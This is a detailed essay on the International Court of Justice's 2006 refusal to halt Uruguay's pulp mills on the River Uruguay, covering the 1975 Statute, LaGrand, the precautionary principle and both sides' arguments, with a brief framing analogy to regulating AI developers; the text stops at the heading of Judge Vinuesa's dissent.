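# The World Court's refusal to halt the River Uruguay pulp mills, and whether AI developers should proceed at their own risk

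## The dispute over the mills and the Court's power to order a halt

*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* was a case between Argentina and Uruguay that ran from May 2006 to April 2010 at the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court. The Court is the United Nations body that decides legal disputes between states. Argentina wanted it to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills, which turn wood into fibre for paper, on the river that forms their border. Argentina feared the mills would harm the water and the fish. Uruguay replied that the mills would meet the strictest standards in the industry and that it was entitled to develop its own side of the river.

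In July 2006 the Court considered whether construction of the mills should stop until it could decide the whole case. It refused to order a halt because it saw no evidence of imminent and irreparable harm, but added that Uruguay would bear the risk of a later ruling against it if it went on building. In January 2007 the Court also refused Uruguay an order against Argentine blockades of the bridges. The final judgment, in 2010, partly favored Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and consult, but it found no unlawful pollution and let the one finished mill keep running.

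In 2006 the Court allowed what can be called proceeding at one's own risk: the builder may continue a disputed activity but must bear the consequences if a later ruling goes against it. Governments could treat AI developers the same way while the dangers of their systems remain uncertain. Whether they should depends a good deal on what made the arrangement acceptable for the mills, if it was acceptable.

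### The river and the two mills

According to the International Court of Justice's final judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), both sites were on the Uruguayan left bank, near the town of Fray Bentos and across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The Spanish company ENCE planned a mill east of the town, near the General San Martín bridge between the two countries. This mill is called CMB after Celulosas de M'Bopicuá, the local company ENCE formed to build it. A few kilometres downstream, the Finnish company Botnia planned the Orion mill, with its own port beside it. ENCE only cleared the ground for its mill, while Botnia finished Orion, so most of the later argument is about Orion.

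By their own figures, both sides had a lot at stake. Uruguay told the Court that the two projects were the largest foreign investment in its history and would bring in more than $350 million a year, about 2 per cent of its gross domestic product. Argentina said that 90 per cent of fish production in the shared stretch of river, over 4,500 tonnes a year, came from the areas the mills would affect. It also noted that Uruguay's own environment directorate, DINAMA, had classed both projects as carrying a risk of major environmental harm.

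A project of this kind needed an initial environmental authorization from Uruguay's environment ministry, which acted on DINAMA's advice. ENCE submitted its environmental impact assessment in July 2002. The joint river commission, CARU, asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again in April 2003. In May 2003 it received a summary written for the public, found it inadequate and asked twice more. The ministry authorized the CMB mill on 9 October 2003.

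The presidents of the two countries met the same day at Anchorena in Uruguay, and their governments have never agreed on what happened there. Argentina says that President Jorge Batlle of Uruguay promised to withhold any authorization until he had dealt with Argentina's environmental concerns. Uruguay says that the two men agreed to handle the CMB mill outside the usual treaty procedure, and that Argentina did not oppose the mill as such. CARU then stopped work for more than six months because the two states could not agree on how to apply that procedure.

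Orion followed a similar course. CARU's members met Botnia's representatives informally in April 2004, and in November CARU asked Uruguay for more information about the company's application. The ministry authorized the Orion mill and its port on 14 February 2005. Uruguay allowed Botnia to clear the site in April and lay concrete foundations in August.

### The procedure under the 1975 Statute

The case centres on the *Statute of the River Uruguay* (1975), a treaty recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series. Argentina and Uruguay signed it at Salto on 26 February 1975 to fulfil a promise in their 1961 boundary treaty to set up joint rules for using the river. The Statute's stated aim is the river's "optimum and rational utilization".

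The 1975 Statute created the Administrative Commission of the River Uruguay (CARU, from its Spanish name). Each state appoints the same number of members, and each national delegation casts one vote, so neither state can outvote the other. CARU is based in Paysandú, Uruguay, has a permanent secretariat, and can make rules on pollution, fishing and navigation.

A state that plans a large project on the river has to go through these steps:

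1. It informs CARU of any works big enough to affect navigation, the river's pattern of flow or the quality of its water. CARU has 30 days to decide, on a preliminary basis, whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state (Article 7).
2. If CARU thinks that it might, or cannot decide, the planning state notifies its neighbour through CARU. It must supply enough technical data for the neighbour to assess the probable effects (also Article 7).
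3. The neighbour has 180 days to reply, counted from the day its delegation holds the complete file. CARU may extend the period for a complex plan (Article 8). If the neighbour raises no objection or does not answer, the planning state may build (Article 9), and the neighbour may inspect the works (Article 10).
4. A neighbour that objects must specify which part of the plan could do significant harm, give its technical reasons and suggest changes (Article 11).
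5. The two states then have another 180 days to reach agreement. If they fail, Article 12 refers them to the chapter on judicial settlement, where Article 60 allows either of them to bring the dispute before the International Court of Justice.

With a complete file and no extensions, the whole procedure takes 390 days, or about thirteen months. If CARU deadlocks, the plan goes to the neighbouring country, which can then examine it properly, so the deadlock does not end the project.

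Lawyers in the case called the duties to inform, notify and negotiate procedural obligations. The treaty also contains substantive obligations, which concern the state of the river itself. Article 41 requires each state to protect the aquatic environment and prevent its pollution by making suitable rules and taking suitable measures. Article 42 makes each state liable to the other for damage from pollution, including pollution by private companies on its territory. Building at its own risk therefore meant that Uruguay would have owed compensation for damage from Botnia's pollution, and could not have avoided liability by blaming the company.

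The treaty does not say whether one state may build after the 180 days of talks run out and the other has gone to the Court, and much of the case depended on this question. Argentina read into Articles 9 and 12 a "no-construction obligation", which barred building until both states agreed or the Court ruled. Uruguay objected that this amounted to a right of veto, which the two states had never given each other. Cases before the Court take years, so an objection could delay a project for several years on Argentina's reading, but for only about thirteen months on Uruguay's. The Court left the question open in 2006 and settled it only in its final judgment.

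### From the first authorization to the final judgment

Events did not follow the treaty's sequence. In May 2005, after Uruguay had authorized both mills, the two governments set up a joint technical group and gave it 180 days to resolve the dispute. The group met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006, while work on the Orion site continued. In March 2006 the two presidents met again, in Santiago de Chile, and Uruguay's president asked both companies to pause work. ENCE stopped for 90 days and Botnia stopped for ten.

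| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2003 | Uruguay authorizes the CMB mill |
| 2 March 2004 | The foreign ministers reach an "understanding" on information and water monitoring; the two states later dispute its meaning |
| 14 February 2005 | Uruguay authorizes the Orion mill |
| 31 May 2005 | The foreign ministers create the joint technical group |
| 31 January and 3 February 2006 | Uruguay, then Argentina, declares that the talks have failed |
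| 4 May 2006 | Argentina brings its case and asks for an immediate halt |
| 13 July 2006 | The Court refuses the halt |
| 21 September 2006 | ENCE announces that it will not build the CMB mill at the planned site |
| 29 November 2006 | Uruguay asks for an order about the bridge blockades |
| 23 January 2007 | The Court refuses that order |
| 9 November 2007 | The Orion mill starts production |
| September to October 2009 | The Court hears the parties on the whole dispute |
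| 20 April 2010 | The Court gives final judgment |

### What Argentina asked for, and the test it had to meet

On 4 May 2006, Argentina opened a case at the International Court of Justice, asking it to find that Uruguay had broken the 1975 Statute. The same day, Argentina filed a separate request for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until a court gives final judgment. The Court's decision on that request, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), divides the request into two parts.

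Argentina's main request was that Uruguay suspend all authorizations for both mills, stop building work on Orion, and ensure that ENCE's voluntary pause at the CMB site continued past its planned end on 28 June 2006. It also asked that Uruguay cooperate in good faith to protect the river, take no further unilateral steps on the mills that were contrary to the 1975 Statute, and do nothing else that might aggravate the dispute or make it harder to settle.

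Argentina asked for a halt because it expected the mills to start production before the Court ruled. Botnia expected to start in August 2007 and ENCE in June 2008, and Argentina's prediction proved correct for Botnia's mill, Orion. Argentina argued that once the mills were built, their location would be a fait accompli that a later judgment could not undo in practice, and that an honest study of whether they belonged elsewhere would come too late.

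The power to grant such a request comes from Article 41 of the Statute of the Court, the treaty that sets out the Court's powers. (Article 41 of the 1975 Statute is a separate provision, on pollution.) The Court's Article 41 allows it to "indicate" measures to preserve either party's rights if the judges consider that circumstances require it. The article contains no further test, but the judges had developed one in earlier cases, and by 2006 a state asking for provisional measures had to satisfy four conditions.

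To order a halt, the Court needed prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty the applicant relied on had to appear, at first sight, to give the Court authority over the case. Both states accepted that Article 60 of the 1975 Statute gave the Court authority over disputes about that treaty. Uruguay objected only that claims about lost tourism and falling property values were outside the treaty, and the Court postponed that question.

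The measures also had to protect the rights in dispute, not some other interest of the applicant. Argentina claimed a right to have Uruguay follow the treaty's procedure, a right to have it not authorize works liable to cause significant damage to the river or Argentina, and a right for the people on the Argentine bank to live in a healthy environment.

The Court also required a danger of irreparable prejudice, which is damage to a disputed right that the final judgment could not repair. Even a serious loss may not meet this condition, because the winning party can wait for the judgment if money or demolition would then fully repair the loss.

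The last requirement was urgency, meaning that the damage had to be likely to occur before the final judgment. The Court also uses the word "imminent" here, and the two states argued about, among other things, how near a danger must be to count as imminent.

In later cases the Court required that the right a claimant wants protected be at least arguable, a condition called plausibility. The majority did not apply such a condition in 2006, and Argentina did not have to show at this stage that it would probably win. The Court would decide who was right later, at the main stage of the case, called the merits. If the Court refused the request, its rules let Argentina make a new one based on new facts.

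Thirteen regular members of the Court and two judges ad hoc heard the request. A judge ad hoc is one whom a party chooses for a single case because no judge of its nationality sits on the Court. Argentina chose Raúl Vinuesa and Uruguay chose Santiago Torres Bernárdez. The Court held the hearing on 8 and 9 June 2006 and refused the request five weeks later by fourteen votes to one, with Vinuesa dissenting.

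### Why the LaGrand judgment raised the stakes

Ten years earlier, a victory for Argentina might have meant much less. Article 41 lets the Court "indicate" provisional measures, and for decades nobody knew for certain whether states had to obey them. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001), a commentary from Cambridge University Press, lists cases from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993 in which states disregarded the Court's orders.

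The question became urgent in the case of two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand. The International Court of Justice's summary, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), gives the history. Police in Arizona arrested the brothers in 1982 after an attempted bank robbery in which the bank's manager died, and a court there sentenced both to death. A treaty required the American authorities to tell the brothers that they had a right to contact the German consulate, but the authorities did not. Arizona executed Karl LaGrand in February 1999. Germany went to the Court on 2 March, the day before Walter LaGrand was due to be executed. On 3 March the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the Court had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

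Germany continued its case and asked the Court to find that ignoring the order was itself a breach of international law. The United States answered that such orders created no legal obligation. In its judgment, the International Court of Justice (2001) first examined the wording of Article 41 and found that the English and French texts differed slightly. The English text uses "indicate", "ought" and "suggested", which sound like advice, while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken", which sounds like a command. Both texts have equal authority, so the law of treaties directs judges to the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. The Court's purpose is to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it cannot do so if one side destroys the disputed right while the case is pending. The Court therefore concluded that provisional measures are binding.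 The judges found, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had broken the order. The Court's press release, *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (International Court of Justice, 2001), notes that the Court had never before ruled that these orders are binding.

In LaGrand, Germany also argued that a state must refrain from any action that might interfere with the subject of a pending case, even without a court order. The United States objected that a government could then stop its opponent's activities merely by filing a claim, which would make provisional measures unnecessary. The no-construction obligation that Argentina claimed would have had much the same effect on the River Uruguay, though it would have come from a treaty between the two states rather than a general rule. Without such an obligation, Argentina needed an order, which required it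 to meet the test for provisional measures.

After LaGrand, an order to stop building would have legally obliged Uruguay to stop, and defying it would have been a separate breach from any breach of the 1975 Statute. The halt could have lasted three years and nine months, from July 2006 to the final judgment, on the basis of a two-day hearing. Uruguay told the Court that a suspension would probably have ended both projects. Because these orders are binding, they are useful to a state that fears irreversible damage, but judges also have reason to want solid evidence before granting one.

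### The precautionary principle in its weak and strong forms

None of the four conditions deals with scientific uncertainty. In 2006 the mills' effects were still largely uncertain, because neither mill had discharged anything into the river. Environmental law addresses such cases through the precautionary principle, whose best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. The Declaration itself uses the milder phrase "precautionary approach".

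Principle 15 is a weak form of the precautionary principle. It rules out only incomplete science as an excuse for doing nothing. Someone still has to identify a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and the remedy has to be worth its cost. A government can accept Principle 15 and still let a mill go ahead if there is little evidence of danger or a halt would be ruinously expensive.

The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity, who must show that it is safe before starting. Argentina argued for something close to this at the merits stage. According to the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment, Argentina contended that the 1975 Statute took a precautionary approach, under which Uruguay had to establish that the Orion mill would cause no significant damage to the environment. As a fallback, Argentina proposed that both states bear the burden equally,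 so that it would have to persuade the judges that the mill was harmful, while Uruguay would have to persuade them that it was harmless. Uruguay replied that a treaty would have to reverse the burden expressly, and that the 1975 Statute did not.

People who agree on the weak form of the precautionary principle can disagree on the strong form, especially when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a mill's effluent might harm a breeding ground for fish, but the studies are too short to tell. The strong form would keep the mill shut, while the weak form leaves open how much evidence of a threat is enough to justify acting. A court could apply the weak form within the Article 41 test by accepting a lower degree of proof from the state that wants the halt. The strong form would shift the burden of proof to the other state. In June 2006, Uruguay would have had to satisfy the judges that its mills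 could do no irreparable damage before the final judgment, and Argentina could have won without proving anything about the river.

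## The Court's view: no halt without evidence of imminent, irreparable harm

The majority left the burden of proof on Argentina, which wanted the halt. In its order of 13 July 2006, the International Court of Justice asked whether anything Argentina feared was both irreparable and likely to happen before the final judgment. It considered in turn the loss of Argentina's right to consultation, the decision to authorize the mills, the building work, and pollution once the mills were running. Fourteen of the fifteen judges concluded that none of these justified stopping work. They did not mention the precautionary principle in their reasons, although lawyers for both states had argued about it at the hearing.

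### Breaches of procedure

Argentina argued that if Uruguay kept building, Argentina's procedural rights under the 1975 Statute would become "purely theoretical", because there is little point in consulting a neighbour about a mill that is already built.

The judges left open whether Uruguay had broken the procedure. They were "not at present convinced" that such a breach would be beyond remedy at the merits stage (paragraph 70). They treated the no-construction obligation the same way (paragraph 71). Even if it existed, the Court could deal with a violation later, so it did not need to interpret the treaty yet. Under this reasoning, Uruguay did not have to name a later remedy that would work, and Argentina had to convince the judges that none would.

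The judges did not name one either. Paul Reichler, an American lawyer for Uruguay, had offered a reason that fits their conclusion. At the hearing on the afternoon of 9 June, he argued that the duties to notify and negotiate exist to protect the river from contamination (International Court of Justice, 2006). If that is their only purpose, skipping them does irreparable harm only where it leads to irreparable contamination, and Argentina would have needed evidence of that anyway. This is probably the best defence of paragraphs 70 and 71, but it gives consultation no value of its own. A neighbour that hears of a plan early may get the mill moved or redesigned at little cost, which is much harder after it is built.

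Reichler also used Argentina's argument in Uruguay's defence. Uruguay claimed a right to build unless and until the Court ruled against it. A halt would have suspended that right for the whole case, and a judgment in Uruguay's favour could not have restored the lost time. Argentina claimed a right to have no mill built while the case was pending, so one of the two states would permanently lose something whatever the Court did in July 2006. The majority did not ask which state had the better claim, and Judge Mohamed Bennouna regretted this omission in a separate opinion.

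### Building a mill and running one

Uruguay's central argument was that a mill under construction discharges no effluent into the river. In the International Court of Justice's record of the hearing on 8 June, Reichler pointed out that Argentina's application attributed the damage to "the placing in service" of the mills. Argentina had begun to stress construction only in its separate request for a halt. Reichler suggested that Argentina's lawyers had shifted the emphasis deliberately because the mills would not open for at least fourteen months, so harm from their operation could hardly count as urgent.

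Several decisions also remained before either mill could operate. ENCE had permission only to move earth and prepare the ground. Botnia could put up buildings but could not yet install machinery. Neither company could start production without further approval from DINAMA, which could add conditions at that point. Companies had to renew their operating permits every three years, and DINAMA could suspend an activity while it investigated a danger. Both companies had also applied for loans from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private business, and the IFC had not yet decided whether to lend.

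Reichler cited the Court's 1997 judgment in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The judges had distinguished a wrongful act from the preparations for it, at least where the state could still abandon the work. On this view, pouring foundations at Fray Bentos was preparation, and only contaminating the river would be wrongful.

The majority accepted the distinction. It found nothing in the record to show that the decision to authorize the mills posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river or to the livelihoods of people on the Argentine bank (paragraph 73). Argentina had not persuaded it that construction did so either (paragraph 74), though the wording there is slightly odd. The order says Argentina failed to show that construction "presents irreparable damage", while the Court's unofficial summary says "a risk of irreparable damage". Read literally,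 the order would require a claimant to prove that the damage will happen, which is much harder than proving a risk. The summary is probably closer to what the judges meant, since they wrote of a "threat" in paragraph 73.

Argentina did claim that construction itself was already causing economic harm, by discouraging investment in tourism in the region and sharply reducing property sales. The judges answered that Argentina had not proved this or shown how a pause would help. Reichler had made the second point at the hearing, arguing that a suspension would not reassure buyers and tourists who stayed away because a mill might open one day, since Uruguay might still win the case and finish the mill. This argument seems right, and it would hold even if Argentina's losses were large.

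The distinction between building and running a mill works less well for Argentina's complaint about the site. Argentina called the location the "worst imaginable" for the river, and construction fixes the location. Alan Boyle, a professor at Edinburgh who also spoke for Uruguay, replied that a site can be a bad one only if the mill on it poses a significant risk of pollution. That brings the argument back to the effluent, but it does not address how hard it would be to move a finished mill. On that point, the Court answered that it could still order Uruguay to take the mill down.

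### The evidence on pollution

Uruguay's case on the mills' operation relied first on the companies' environmental impact assessments. Boyle told the judges that DINAMA had made both companies revise their assessments substantially, and that residents of neighbouring Argentine towns had commented on them in writing or at public hearings. The companies had modelled the whole width of the river, and in DINAMA's view even the worst case showed the effluent diluting quickly and staying mostly on the Uruguayan side. The IFC had also commissioned a study of the two mills' combined effects. According to Boyle, the study predicted that the treated waste would dilute rapidly to undetectable levels and found no cumulative impact on Argentina.

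Uruguay also promised that the mills would meet its own water law, the water quality standards that both states had agreed in CARU, and the European Union's "best available techniques". The EU techniques are reference standards for the cleanest practical way to run a given kind of plant, and every pulp mill in Europe had to comply with them by 2007. Boyle stressed that meeting these standards did not mean zero pollution. CARU's own rules set permitted levels for arsenic, cyanide, mercury and other poisons, and Uruguay read the 1975 Statute as prohibiting only discharges that pushed the river above such levels.

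CARU had sampled the river near the sites during 2005, and Uruguay had continued the sampling since. Uruguay reported no contamination from the building work, and Argentina offered no evidence to the contrary. These results supported the finding about construction in paragraph 74, but they provided no evidence about effluent because the mills had not yet produced any.

Uruguay could also quote Argentine officials. At a CARU meeting in May 2004, Argentina's chief technical adviser there said that no technical report showed irreversible damage on a scale that would justify opposing the plant. In March 2005, Argentina's minister of health and environment told its senate that the country was unlikely to suffer, given the distances, the technology and the river's capacity to dilute the waste. These statements made it harder for Argentina to say a year later that the danger was plain, though they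 did not settle any scientific question.

Argentina said that Uruguay had allowed the ENCE mill emissions more than twelve times the average limit for similar plants in Canada. Its most useful document was the Hatfield Report of April 2006, which two Canadian experts, Wayne Dwernychuk and Neil McCubbin, had written for the IFC as a review of a draft of the study on combined effects. When the IFC (2006) released the report, it acknowledged that the experts wanted more information and analysis before anyone could accurately determine the mills' impact.

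Each side quoted the half that suited it. In the French record of Argentina's reply on 9 June, published by the International Court of Justice (2006), its counsel relied on the report to show that many serious questions remained open, while taking no position on whether the report was valid. Boyle read out a sentence in which the two experts called fears of catastrophic damage "unsupported, unreasonable" and contrary to experience at other modern mills. Both quotations were fair. In Hatfield Consultants' *Cumulative Impact Study* (2006), Dwernychuk and McCubbin list ten weaknesses in the draft study and the assessments behind it, several of them serious:

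- Neither mill would recover and burn about half of the effluent from bleaching, as the European standards envisaged. Doing so would have cut most of the individual pollutants in the effluent by roughly 25 to 50 per cent.
- The companies had described their designs too vaguely for anyone to confirm that they would use the best available techniques in other respects.
- Nobody independent seemed to have checked the companies' estimates of what they would discharge.
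- There was little data on the river's water and wildlife, especially in the bay downstream of Botnia's outlet, where pollutants might build up.
- The authors of the draft had promised "undetectable levels" of dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds, without giving the detection limit. Experienced laboratories could detect one part per quadrillion of the most dangerous type.

Dwernychuk and McCubbin nonetheless thought many of the faults came from missing information rather than bad design, and they found no reason to predict catastrophe.

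On the second day of the hearing, Boyle tried to limit the damage by saying that the two experts had criticized the IFC's study, not DINAMA's assessments. This answer was weak because the experts had also reviewed the assessments that ENCE and Botnia wrote and DINAMA approved, and had complained that much of Botnia's text was copied from the European guidance. The missing treatment of bleaching effluent is also hard to reconcile with Uruguay's assurance that the mills would fully meet European standards.

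Boyle had a stronger-looking answer on dioxins in a sworn statement from Adriaan van Heiningen, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Maine. He said that mills of this modern type no longer produced dioxins, and that no scientist in the field would disagree. But Uruguay filed the statement on the last afternoon of the hearing and withdrew it after Argentina objected, so the Court decided the request without it.

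On this evidence, the majority found that Argentina had not provided evidence "that suggests" that pollution from the mills would cause irreparable damage to the river (paragraph 75). This is a fairly low standard. Argentina needed only some evidence pointing towards such damage, rather than proof of it, but a list of gaps in a study does not point either way. The majority's case is strongest here, because almost any large project has gaps in its evidence early on, and a state that could stop its neighbour by pointing to them would win nearly every time. The weakness is that ENCE and Botnia held most of the missing information, and one of Argentina's complaints was that Uruguay had not passed enough of it on.

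The IFC filled many of the gaps within months. The IFC (2006) action plan came out in May, before the hearing, and the final study in October, after the order. By then the IFC (2006) was confident that both mills would comply with its environmental policies. A Botnia press release carried by Cision (2006) quotes Dwernychuk and McCubbin as satisfied that the revised study dealt with the issues they had raised. This favours the majority, since the checking was done more than a year before a mill opened, but the judges could not have known in July how it would turn out.

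### Whether August 2007 was imminent

The majority added that the threat of pollution was "in any event" not imminent, since the mills would not open before August 2007 and June 2008. The words "in any event" show that this was an additional reason, so Argentina would still have failed for lack of evidence of irreparable damage even if Orion had been due to open the next week.

The lack of imminence is the less convincing of the Court's two reasons. The test for urgency is whether the harm is likely to occur before the final judgment, and Argentina argued that the opening of the mills was imminent "in judicial terms" because it would come well before then. Thirteen months is a short time for an international lawsuit, and Orion in fact ran for almost two and a half years before the final judgment.

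Perhaps the judges hoped to rule sooner. On the day of the order, Ku (2006) predicted in a legal blog post, *ICJ Rejects Argentina’s Request for Provisional Measures*, that the case would drag on for years. A reader, Tobias Thienel, replied that the refusal suggested the judges meant to rule soon, in which case the danger was not imminent because the judgment would come first. Ku's prediction proved more accurate.

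A better defence of the timing is that Argentina could make a new request based on new facts, as the Court confirmed in paragraph 86. Reichler had explained that Argentina could come back before Orion opened if DINAMA issued an operating permit without adequate safeguards and the World Bank's lenders attached no proper conditions of their own. He quoted Alain Pellet, by then one of Argentina's lawyers, who had told the Court in an earlier case that a mere possibility of harm is incompatible with urgency, and that the other side could always submit a new request if the situation changed.

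So in July 2006 the majority had to decide only whether building could safely continue for the time being, with another chance to intervene once Argentina knew more. That was much easier than deciding whether Orion could safely run for years, and refusing the request was reasonable. But this approach depends on evidence arriving in time. New facts about permits and designs could emerge before the mill opened, though the most direct evidence of the effluent's effect on the river could come only afterwards, when any damage would already have begun.

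### The cost of a halt to Uruguay

Uruguay also argued that a halt would itself do irreparable harm. Building the two mills would cost about $1.5 billion, and Uruguay expected them to add $600 million a year to its exports. Uruguay's undersecretary of industry, Martín Ponce de León, and a director of Botnia's South American business gave sworn statements supporting the claim that a suspension would probably end both projects. The companies had told Uruguay that they could not leave so much capital idle until the Court decided the case. They would take their investment to another country, and Uruguay could not stop them.

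Argentina thought a suspension was reasonable because the work was still at an early stage. It added that Uruguay's president had accepted the principle in March, when he asked both companies to pause. Reichler answered that this request was part of a deal in which Argentina's president would simultaneously call for an end to the bridge blockades, and that the Argentine protesters had refused to leave.

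The judges recorded Uruguay's argument about its losses but did not rely on it. Once they found that Argentina had not shown an urgent danger of irreparable damage, its request failed regardless of what a halt would have cost Uruguay. The judges therefore did not decide how large a loss a builder should have to accept when the evidence of danger is stronger than Argentina's, which limits the order's use as a guide elsewhere.

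### What it meant to bear "all risks"

After refusing to order a halt, the Court warned in paragraph 78 that by going ahead, Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits". It also said that building at the present site could not create a fait accompli. In support, it quoted its earlier statement in the Great Belt case, a dispute over a Danish bridge, that judges might still order a state to stop, modify or dismantle works that infringed a legal right.

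Speaking for Uruguay, Reichler told the judges on 8 June that the country should decide whether to risk building, and that it "would have to live with that result" if the Court later ordered the mills closed or dismantled. This offer helped Uruguay's case because it answered the charge that construction would limit what the Court could later order. It also made it harder for Uruguay to plead later that a finished mill was too expensive to remove.

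The word "necessarily" suggests that the judges were describing a legal consequence, not imposing a condition. The only decision in the order's final paragraph is the refusal. Uruguay did not have to deposit money, take out insurance, slow the work or design the mills to be easy to remove. The only protection was that Uruguay could not use the existence of the mills as a defence if it lost the case. The Court said only that nobody could rule out a demolition order in advance, which is well short of promising one.

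The risk in paragraph 78 is the legal risk of losing the case. The Court could not transfer to Uruguay the physical risk that effluent would harm the river and the people who lived beside it. If Orion had ruined a fish breeding ground in its first year, fishermen on the Argentine bank would have lost their catch at once. Uruguay would have paid only later, and the fishermen would have borne any losses that Argentina could not prove were caused by the mill and were Uruguay's responsibility under the 1975 Statute.

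Uruguay could also face legal consequences without any physical harm to people downstream. It might lose on procedure, for failing to notify Argentina properly, while the river remained as clean as before.

For this reason, paragraph 78 makes sense only together with paragraph 75. It is fair enough to let a state build and make it answer for the result if money, repairs or demolition can put the possible damage right. But a warning that the builder bears all risks is little comfort if the damage is irreparable, because no later judgment can restore what is gone. The majority could rely on this warning because it had already found no evidence of irreparable damage, though the warning could not make up for an error in that finding.

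The refusal did not indicate who would win the case. According to the Associated Press' *UN Court Says* (2006), the Court's president, Rosalyn Higgins, told reporters that the judges had not rejected Argentina's arguments about the legality of the mills' location. Susana Ruiz Cerutti, who led Argentina's legal team, said she was disappointed but would be back to argue the full case.

### Uruguay's assurances

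The Court relied mainly on Uruguay's promises in dealing with the rest of Argentina's request, which sought orders on cooperation and on not aggravating the dispute. Héctor Gros Espiell, who represented the Uruguayan government at the hearing, closed its case on 9 June. In the English version of that speech, the International Court of Justice's *CR 2006/49 (translation)* (2006), he repeated that Uruguay intended to comply in full with the 1975 Statute, offered continuous joint monitoring with Argentina, and promised that the mills would follow the European standards due in 2007. The day before, he had said that Uruguay would withdraw the mills' operating permits if they broke its conditions.

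The judges reminded both states that they had to carry out the treaty's consultation procedures in good faith, and encouraged them to avoid anything that might make a settlement harder (paragraph 82). Uruguay had already promised much of what Argentina wanted the Court to order, and the judges recalled two of its assurances, on compliance with the 1975 Statute and on joint monitoring (paragraph 83). They took note of these "in particular" and saw no grounds for the remaining orders (paragraph 84).

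A promise was weaker than an order because defying an order had been a breach in itself since LaGrand, whereas the Court took note of Uruguay's commitments without saying what would follow if Uruguay broke them. Judge ad hoc Vinuesa, the lone dissenter, wanted a temporary halt to guarantee those commitments. But the majority had some reason to trust Uruguay. The country was already bound by the 1975 Statute, its laws let DINAMA close a mill that broke the limits, and Reichler cited a 2003 case in which the Court had relied on France's account of what French law allowed.

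Joint monitoring would work only if Argentina cooperated. Boyle told the Court that Argentina had pulled out of CARU's monitoring shortly before it sued, and had turned down Uruguay's other invitations. Even if both states took part, sampling the water could only detect pollution that had already entered it. That would help with a slow build-up, because DINAMA could suspend the mill before the damage became permanent. Protection against a large accidental spill would depend on the mills' storage tanks and spill controls, which Dwernychuk and McCubbin had found too poorly described to assess.

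## The opposing view: serious doubt is enough to pause construction

Argentina's main complaint was that Uruguay had started building the mills before consulting it, although the 1975 Statute required consultation first. If that was right, the judges could stop the work without settling any question about effluent, so Argentina did not think it had to prove that the mills would ruin the river. Raúl Vinuesa, Argentina's judge ad hoc, accepted much of this argument and would have ordered a pause. Judge Mohamed Bennouna voted against a pause but thought the majority had avoided the hardest question in the case.

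### Argentina's case for stopping first

On the first morning of the hearings, 8 June, Susana Ruiz Cerutti, who led Argentina's team, stressed the word "prior", arguing that a duty of prior notification includes a duty not to authorize or build anything until the procedure is complete (International Court of Justice, 2006). She used the phrase "Notify before destroying" to sum up the two states' wish to assess risky projects before it was too late.

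Philippe Sands, a London law professor on the same team, based the no-construction obligation on Article 9 of the 1975 Statute, which lets a state build if its neighbour does not object. Argentina had objected, so Sands concluded that Uruguay could not build. According to the International Court of Justice's order, he argued that work could otherwise proceed only on conditions set by the Court, which had not set any.

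Argentina also claimed that it would permanently lose its rights if it had to wait for the judgment. It said the treaty entitled it to be told about the works before they began, to give views that Uruguay would take into account in the design, and to have the Court settle any disagreement before construction. Once the mills were standing, it argued, there would "no longer be any obligation to be discharged". It is hard to see how a state could make up for holding a consultation only after the building is finished.

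The choice of site was Argentina's best example. In May 2005 its foreign minister, Rafael Bielsa, asked Uruguay to consider moving the mills and to leave things as they were for 180 days while experts studied the combined effects. Botnia had not yet laid any foundations, so moving Orion would have been fairly cheap. When the joint technical group met that August, Argentina asked why Uruguay had chosen these sites, and Uruguay declined to explain what it called a "sovereign decision". Work continued, and moving the mill became more expensive every month.

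Marcelo Kohen, a professor in Geneva, used CARU's minutes to show that Uruguay had skipped the procedure. According to the International Court of Justice (2006) record of the morning of 9 June, he told the judges that when CARU met on 10 October 2003, it was still waiting for documents on the CMB mill, which Uruguay had authorized the day before. A week later the head of Uruguay's delegation told CARU that the project had not reached it. In May 2005, after Argentina complained that Uruguay had bypassed the procedure for both mills, the head of Uruguay's delegation agreed with Argentina's account of events.

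This was stronger evidence than anything Argentina had about the water. But earlier that year Kohen himself had written in the Argentine newspaper *Clarín* that it made "little sense" to go to the Court merely to show a breach of the consultation rules, and had warned that the judges interpreted urgency and irreparable harm strictly. Paul Reichler, for Uruguay, read the passage aloud that afternoon.

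Alain Pellet, another of Argentina's lawyers, found two precedents in which judges had acted despite scientific doubt, both from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg that hears disputes about the oceans. In a 1999 case about southern bluefin tuna, the tribunal could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence but still ordered urgent measures to protect the stock. In 2003 it told Singapore not to reclaim land in ways that might irreparably harm Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment.

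Reichler had good answers to both, which the International Court of Justice recorded that afternoon. Everyone in the tuna case agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever, so the danger was not in doubt. In the Singapore case, the tribunal had refused Malaysia's request to halt all the works. Reichler added a third case, in which Ireland had tried to stop a British nuclear fuel plant from opening. Sands had represented Ireland too, and had lost with much the same argument about procedural rights. Still, the Singapore order helped Argentina in one respect. The tribunal had made the two states exchange information and assess the risks while work continued, which was a middle course between a full halt and no order.

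### Vinuesa's dissent

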